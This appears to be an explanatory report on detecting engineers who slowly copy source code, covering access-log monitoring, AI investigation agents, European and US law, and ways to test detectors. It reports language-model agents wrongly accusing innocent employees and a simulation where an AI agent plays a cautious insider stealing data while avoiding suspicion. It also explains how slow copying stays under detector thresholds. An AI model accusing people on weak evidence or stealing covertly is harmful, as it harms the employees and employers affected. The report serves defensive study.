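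The agents did worse when the attacker had valid credentials. In the source code scenario, someone uses a developer's account to list and clone several private repositories, searches them for passwords and keys, and takes files from the build system. Depending on their design, the agents reached 57% to 83% of the conclusions a competent investigator should reach, compared with 91% to 96% across all scenarios. They found 56% to 83% of the attack's events. Amouyal and colleagues explain that no single event in such a case is malicious, so an agent has to notice an unusual volume, an unfamiliar repository or an odd time of day.

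That scenario lasts only hours. The benchmark includes slower attacks, but its simulated companies had only about 30 days of logs. In one of these attacks, a malicious app gradually removes email and documents, and the agents found just 44% of the events. They usually noticed the first suspicious event but failed to follow what happened later. This suggests that agents would also struggle to connect repository reads across a year, although the test didn't include slow copying of code.

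A bigger limitation is that all 74 simulated scenarios are attacks. At the base rates calculated earlier, a reviewer mostly needs to recognize innocent cases, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would wrongly accuse someone. The 61% to 72% precision applies to the items in a report, not to the people under investigation. The researchers also work for Legion Security, which sells AI for security investigations, although they conclude that it would be hard to let current agents investigate alone.

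It therefore seems sensible to use agents to gather evidence, for example by matching reads to tickets or separating CI jobs from manual work. A person should check the evidence, particularly anything that counts against the engineer. The company also has to restrict what each agent can read, or the investigation will give another program broad access to staff records and source code.

### Legal limits

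#### Privacy law and works councils in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers access logs that identify people. An employer has to tell staff what it collects, why, and how long it keeps the data, but it generally doesn't have to reveal the exact alert threshold. With limited exceptions, the law also bars employers from making fully automated decisions with serious consequences, so a high score can't be enough to dismiss someone.

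Monitoring must also be proportionate, which means necessary for its purpose and no more intrusive than that purpose requires. This is harder when the company is looking for gradual accumulation rather than sudden theft, because it has to keep years of records of what everyone reads. It can reduce the intrusion by storing only the first and latest read of each file, replacing names with codes until an alert occurs, and keeping long-term records only for its most sensitive systems.

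Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show the limits on monitoring employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's private messages and dismissed him. The court ruled in his favor, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance how extensive its monitoring would be. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the manager already had good reason to suspect serious theft and used them for only ten days. A baseline that covers every engineer for years, without prior suspicion, is much closer to monitoring that requires clear notice.

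In German workplaces with an elected works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation board can decide. Courts apply this rule even if the employer has another purpose for the technology, so it would probably cover a repository baseline. A works council can negotiate who may see employees' names, how long the company keeps records, and a ban on using the data to judge performance.

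#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies some workplace systems as high-risk, including those meant to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Employers that use such a system will have to inform affected workers and their representatives beforehand, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, according to the amendment text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. If Google uses Facade on staff in Europe, this exemption could keep it outside the high-risk rules for years. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only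 one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The rules may not cover every detector. A neural network such as Facade meets the law's definition of AI, but a detection rule written entirely by people doesn't, and a simple comparison with an average may not either. An employer could also argue that it is monitoring threats to its code, not evaluating workers.

The European Commission's draft guidelines make that argument harder to defend. Law firm summaries report that the guidelines cover tools that monitor behavior or affect dismissal (DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*) and that the rules may also protect contractors (ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). According to BRCC's commentary, *When does AI become "high-risk"?*, a system may still be high-risk when a person makes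 the final decision, if that person routinely relies on automated risk flags.

#### The United States

No general federal law in the United States requires a private employer to tell staff that it monitors work systems. The main federal statute restricts the interception of communications and usually does not cover a company's log of access to its own repository.

Some states require employers to notify employees about monitoring. Since 2022, New York employers that monitor email, phone or internet use have had to tell new employees in writing and obtain an acknowledgment. Connecticut's law more broadly covers information about employees' activities that an employer collects by computer. It allows monitoring without notice when the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct and expects the monitoring to produce evidence. In California, larger businesses have to tell employees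 what personal information they collect and why.

These laws mostly govern disclosure and do little to protect an engineer from a mistaken alert. In most states, a private employer can usually dismiss someone without proving misconduct, so an engineer may lose a job over an unexplained pattern of reads that would not convince a court. The company's own review procedure therefore matters more.

### Who attracts false alerts

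Some engineers are more likely than others to trigger false alerts. As the peer comparisons showed, security, build and reliability engineers look unusual because of their work. A system whose baseline averages the last six months would also tend to flag people returning from parental or medical leave. After six months away, an engineer's baseline is zero, so an ordinary month of 300 new files looks like an enormous increase. Leaving months of absence out of the baseline solves this.

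Reviewers can add their own bias. Several of the best-known prosecutions involve engineers with ties to China, and a reviewer who knows this may be slower to accept an innocent explanation from a Chinese colleague. Hiding names and nationalities early in a review reduces this risk, and reviewers don't need either to determine whether a ticket explains a set of reads.

Kantchelian and colleagues write that Google's Facade system describes people using only information that is visible within the company, and ignores private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing. Google also explains the method to its staff and checks whether Facade flags some categories of employees too often. The paper doesn't give the results of that check, so outsiders can't tell how fair the system is.

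A simple version of this check compares a group's alerts with its share of the engineers. If a company has 2,000 engineers and 20 alerts a month, a group of 40 would be expected to receive about five alerts a year. If alerts were independent, the group would receive ten or more in a year by chance only about once in 40 years, so the company should look for the cause if that happens. It should also compare how often reviews lead to searches or discipline, because reviewers can treat groups differently even if the detector flags them equally.

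Checking for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act permits such checks only when other data would not be enough. The company must protect the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

#### Staff who gather evidence of wrongdoing

An employee who suspects fraud or a concealed safety problem may spend weeks reading files outside their job without a ticket or their manager's knowledge. In the logs, this can look the same as slow theft. An alert could then expose the employee to the people they were investigating.

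The law gives some protection to employees who copy code to report wrongdoing. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive generally protects employees from liability for how they obtained the information they report, unless obtaining it was a separate crime. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither law gives employees a general right to keep a working copy of the company's software.

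The review procedure should include someone outside the engineer's chain of command who can recognize a possible whistleblower. Reviewers should not have access to reports made through the company's confidential channel, because a reviewer trying to explain unusual reads could otherwise discover who made a complaint.

### Whether the monitoring is worth it

Without monitoring to detect misuse, a company may restrict what engineers can read, which would slow all of them down to stop a few thieves. After a leak, access logs may also show that a suspected engineer never obtained the stolen files. Some would-be thieves may give up if they know the company keeps a long record of access.

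The case against this kind of monitoring is strongest for slow theft, which it is meant to find. A team that reviews 20 alerts a month would investigate 240 cases a year, almost all of them about innocent people, and could still miss the thief. Engineers who know that reading unfamiliar code attracts attention may stop exploring, and the company would lose some of the benefit of open access. Managers may also want to use the detailed record of everyone's reading to judge who works hardest.

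Both arguments are reasons to monitor a few valuable systems closely rather than the whole codebase. If only 100 of the 2,000 engineers can read a sensitive system, a 2.5% false positive rate flags two or three innocent people a month instead of 50. With 20 reviews a month, the team could check all 100 people's coverage every five months without an anomaly detector, so no one would come under suspicion just for being unusual. An engineer who copied 250 files a month would have at most 1,250 of the system's 3,000 files by the first review.

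## Testing whether a slow copier would be caught

Precision calculations depend on recall, which a company can't measure from its own thefts because there are too few. A company with 2,000 engineers might have one code thief in a given year or none. If its detector finds nobody, the company can't tell whether nobody stole anything or the detector missed the theft.

Researchers get around this by creating thefts whose details they know. They can add invented thefts to real logs, ask volunteers to act as thieves, or simulate a whole organization, including its honest staff. They can also run a field trial, in which a detector monitors a company's real activity and the company's analysts judge the alerts.

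| Kind of test | Honest activity | Thefts | Main weakness for slow copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts added to real logs | Real | Invented | A real thief may copy differently |
| Volunteers | Real | Acted | A year of copying takes a year to test |
| Synthetic organization | Simulated | Simulated | Honest staff may be too predictable |
| Field trial | Real | Unknown | Nobody knows what the detector missed |

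### Thefts added to real logs

Adding thefts to real logs keeps the irregularity of honest work, which is hard to simulate. Gates and colleagues did this with their repository logs. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues tested a system called PRODIGAL on a larger scale, at an unnamed organization with about 5,500 computer users. Monitoring software on the users' machines recorded about 5.5 million actions a day, including logins, file use, emails and web visits.

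To test PRODIGAL, a separate team led by CERT scripted fictional crimes based on real cases. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The team chose real users whose jobs and habits suited the characters in each script, then added the characters' actions to those users' activity records. Reusing a script with different users, or in a different month, produced a new test. PRODIGAL's developers learned which activity had been added only after they had produced their results.

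In the main crime in the PRODIGAL tests, three insiders used messages and email to plan a rival company and stole intellectual property for it. CERT's team added 13 insiders to the logs for September 2012 and six to those for October. The September insiders accounted for 98 user-days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day.

PRODIGAL's best daily method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.970 in September and 0.979 in October. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen theft day ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5. But a month contained about 120,000 user-days, so a theft day could rank above 97% of the innocent days and still have more than 3,000 of them ahead of it.

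A team that can review only a limited number of alerts needs thefts to rank near the top of the list. In September, the method that scored 0.970 placed only three of the 98 theft days in the top 500, a cutoff that gives the team about 25 cases per working day. Another detector, designed to catch small groups that steal from their employer to start a competitor, scored only 0.806 but placed 43 theft days in the top 500. Its overall score was lower partly because it ignored a third of the theft days.

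These results provide little evidence about gradual copying, because the average inserted insider was active on only seven or eight days in the month. The best daily method also compared each day with the same person's other days in the period. If an engineer copied a dozen files every working day, activity would be higher on all of those days and none would stand out.

A method that compared people's monthly totals is more relevant. It ranked all six October insiders in the top 5% of users, but that group is about 275 people to review. The method also still covered only one month.

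PRODIGAL's detector for suspicious web use did badly because the crimes inserted into the test data involved little web activity. Senator and colleagues conclude that such measurements are only as good as the crimes in the test. By the same reasoning, a company that tests only quick thefts could reject a detector that would catch a slow copier.

### Volunteers and field trials

Volunteers can do things that the people running a test would not have thought of. The fifteen employees who tested Facade chose what to search for and open, but they had only two weeks. A year-long exercise would be expensive, and volunteers who really copied the files would create the kind of copy the company wants to prevent.

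Kantchelian and colleagues counted a volunteer as caught once they ranked high enough for a reviewer to audit them. This assumes that the audit would expose the volunteer, which is fair for someone who has been searching for unreleased hardware designs. But a reviewer who looked at one month of a slow copier's reading might well clear them.

*Insider-threat detection* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) describes field trials, each about six months long, of a University of Oxford detector at three multinational companies. The detector raised alerts by comparing a person's daily activity with their past activity, and raised a further alert when the pattern of those alerts became unusual. The researchers intended this second step partly to catch insiders who stay just below the normal limits.

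#### Organization A

Organization A, an IT services company, supplied five months of logs for 4,330 users, including 197 million records from its main repository. The company knew of no insider attacks, and the researchers added none, so the trial could not measure recall.

With a 30-day baseline, the detector produced 24,951 alerts in 70 days, or roughly one per user every twelve days. The total was high partly because the researchers tried 27 kinds of anomaly. The company's analysts investigated some of the most extreme cases and confirmed no attacks. One employee had decrypted a very large number of files to copy them to other drives, for legitimate reasons. The analysts were surprised that they hadn't noticed this.

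The length of the baseline changed who looked suspicious. One person had the most alerts under a 30-day baseline but no longer ranked first when the researchers extended it to 60 days, because most of that person's unusual activity then fell inside the baseline.

#### Organizations B and C

Organization B, an energy company, had staff act out eight insider attacks while appearing to work normally. The detector found one, the only one it could have detected, because the other seven were either missing from the data or took place during the 60-day baseline period. A single detectable attack is too little evidence to estimate recall. The insider it caught also triggered five severe alerts in one day, which a patient copier would avoid.

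At Organization C, another energy company, the detector raised about 75,000 alerts in 30 days. Privacy concerns prevented the analysts from giving feedback on them, so nobody could say how many were worth raising.

#### What the trials revealed

Real employees varied much more than the simulated ones the researchers had used to develop the detector. A limit of three standard deviations had worked on synthetic data but produced too many alerts at real companies. Limits also didn't transfer between companies. Organization C's staff broke the email rules far more often than Organization A's, even though the researchers had set looser limits for Organization C.

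Poor records caused many of the other problems. None of the companies had a structured list of job roles, so the researchers put everyone in one peer group and learned nothing useful from it. Many logs identified a network address but not a person. Outside contractors held some of the data, and one wanted payment for access.

Organization A's logging software returned only the past 90 days, so the researchers collected new data for another two months to get five months in total. A company with the same limit would have to collect data for most of a year before it could test whether it would catch an engineer who copied code over a full year.

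Erola and colleagues asked analysts whether the flagged behavior was abnormal, but for ethical reasons did not try to determine whether anyone had committed a crime. A field trial of this kind can measure the workload and whether alerts make sense to reviewers, but not how many thieves the detector missed.

### Synthetic organizations

Researchers who can't obtain real logs usually use CERT's synthetic logs. Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain in *Bridging the Gap* how they generated the data for the US defense research program that also funded PRODIGAL. They simulated the records that monitoring software would collect from every workstation in a large organization over 500 days.

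Each simulated employee has coworkers, friends, a computer, interests and a personality, some of which affect one another. In one scenario, layoffs reduce an employee's job satisfaction, which makes the employee less punctual. The angry employee then uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain. Counterintelligence experts helped write the simulated crimes.

The data are popular because they put no real person's privacy at risk, so anyone can use them and researchers can compare detectors on the same thefts. They are also completely labeled, whereas a real company's log may contain crimes that nobody has discovered.

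Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data to model their synthetic logs on, so they chose most of the settings for normal behavior by judgment. The synthetic logs were much cleaner than the real ones that the program later used. Glasser and Lindauer warn that such data can confirm that a detector finds, for example, the heaviest 0.1% of USB users, but can't show that those people are more likely to be thieves.

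Kantchelian and colleagues object that the innocent activity comes from random sampling and is far more predictable than what they see at Google. A detector tested on it may therefore raise fewer false alarms than it would at a real company.

The error could be especially large for slow copying, because detection delay grows with the square of the normal variation in reading. If simulated employees' reading varied half as much from month to month as real employees' reading does, the detection delay in a test would be a quarter of the real delay.

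Newer simulations suggest that the CERT data are too easy. *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to play both honest and malicious employees. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.83 on Chimera's data, compared with 0.99 on CERT's.

#### OrgForge-IT

OrgForge-IT simulates a small software company over 51 days. One of its three insiders is negligent, one is disgruntled and one is malicious. Of the simulation's 2,904 records, 106 are evidence of the insiders' misconduct. The malicious insider's activity includes cloning an unusually large number of repositories, so this is one of the few tests with evidence from code access.

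Flynt gave the records to ten language models. All ten identified the malicious insider, but none correctly cited the cloning as evidence. The scoring required an exact label, so a model that described the cloning in other words would have received no credit. The models had plenty of other evidence, such as emails to a personal address.

False accusations were common. Eight of the models accused an innocent employee whose account the insider had broken into. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees before any misconduct had occurred.

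The cloning in OrgForge-IT is a sudden spike. The first stage of screening looks at one week at a time and passes someone on for closer investigation only if that week contains at least two warning signs. An engineer who copies a dozen files a day might never trigger even one.

#### A cautious insider

Few simulations include an insider who tries to avoid attention. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents play all the employees, one of whom is instructed to steal information cautiously. Coworkers suspected this insider less often than they suspected a random innocent colleague.

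The monitoring scores were no better than chance at finding even a careless insider, so the experiment couldn't show whether being cautious helps an insider evade a working detector. The experiment also simulated chat messages rather than repository reads, and the simulation failed the study's own check against real communication patterns.

### The missing test

There appears to be no published test of whether a detector can use the access log to identify someone who copies code from a repository over several months. The closest studies each lack an essential part of such a test.

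Gates and colleagues used real repository logs, but their simulated thefts were all sudden. Organization A supplied five months of repository records with no known thefts. The CERT data include attacks with a median length of more than 50 days, but the simulated monitoring software ran on workstations, so the data contain no logs from a code server.

Estimates of how quickly a company could detect slow copying are calculated from assumed reading patterns, so a company that wants a better estimate has to run its own test.

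### Replaying slow copying into a company's own logs

The most practical test is to add simulated copying to a year of the company's own repository logs, then run the detector on them to see how it would have responded each month. Testing a year of copying this way takes only as long as processing the logs, and nobody has to copy any code. The company needs at least two years of records, one to establish the baselines and one for the test.

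#### Creating the copiers

The company should choose engineers at random from several job roles, such as product, security, build and reliability engineering. For each engineer, it needs two target systems, one the engineer works on and one that belongs to another team. It should list the files each system needs to build and run, so the test measures progress toward a working copy.

The test then adds reads of files the engineer hasn't yet obtained, for example at 50, 100 and 250 files a month. These reads should fall on days when the engineer was working and use the engineer's normal route. A few runs should send the reads through a coding agent, since a real thief could do that. It's also worth including one sudden theft of the whole system, because the results for slower copying hardly matter if the detector misses that.

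Whoever designs the copying shouldn't be responsible for the detector, and should keep the list of copiers private until the results are final. CERT's team did this for PRODIGAL. Replacing names with codes would also help, because the test may flag real behavior that looks suspicious. The company should decide in advance who will handle such cases.

#### Running the months in order

The simulated copier's reads have to be added to the raw log, before any step that removes duplicates or filters out common activity. They also have to enter the baselines as the months pass, as a real copier's reads would.

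Each month's scores should use only information available at the time. For example, the company should set the alert threshold from the previous year's scores, and peer groups should reflect who was on each team that month.

Each simulated copier needs a separate copy of the log, or at least a different team. If five members of one team all copy the same system, each one's access will look normal compared with the others'.

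#### Counting the results

For each combination of role, target and speed, the company should report the median number of months to the first alert and the copier's coverage at that point. The calculation has to include copiers who never trigger an alert. Otherwise, a detector that caught one copier in the first month and missed the other 49 would appear very fast.

Some copiers will trigger an alert by chance. If the detector flags 20 of 2,000 honest engineers each month, and alerts are independent from month to month, about 11% of honest engineers will receive at least one alert in a year. The company should therefore also run the test on the same engineers without the added reads. If the detector flags 12% of them with the added reads and 11% without, it is detecting almost none of the copying.

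With 50 copiers in each combination, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This is precise enough to tell a useful detector from a useless one, but not to choose between two similar products.

The table gives invented results for a company with 1,800 product engineers and 200 build engineers. Each target system has 3,000 files. Product engineers have already obtained 30% of their own system for work, and no engineer has obtained any of the other team's system.

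| Role and target | Files copied each month | Median months to first alert | Coverage by then | False alerts each month for that role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineer, another team's system | 250 | 2 | 17% | 14 |
| Product engineer, another team's system | 50 | 5 | 8% | 14 |
| Product engineer, own system | 250 | 7 | 88% | 14 |
| Product engineer, own system | 50 | None in 12 months | 50% | 14 |
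| Build engineer, another team's system | 250 | 9 | 75% | 6 |
| Build engineer, another team's system | 50 | None in 12 months | 20% | 6 |

The detector works well when product engineers copy another team's code and badly in the other cases, a difference that a single average would mostly hide. Build engineers are a tenth of the staff but account for 30% of the false alerts, and the detector still finds their copying late.

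#### What should count as failure

The company should define failure before it runs the test. A reasonable rule is that the detector fails for a given combination if the median copier reaches 50% coverage before the first alert. A copy may work with only 60% of the files. At 250 files a month, a copier flagged at 50% would reach 58% during a month-long investigation, so a 50% limit leaves just enough time to act.

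By this rule, the detector passes the first two rows and fails the next three. The last row is undecided because the test covers only one year, and in that time the build engineer copies just 20% of the system. At that speed the whole copy would take five years, so the company would need longer logs to find out whether an alert would come in time.

The detector should also fail if it can meet the limit only by exceeding the alert budget, or if it flags copiers hardly more often than it flags the same engineers without the added reads. The company should also test its reviewers, because early alerts don't help if reviewers clear most of the copiers. It can mix some of the simulated cases with ordinary alerts and ask reviewers to investigate them without knowing which are which.
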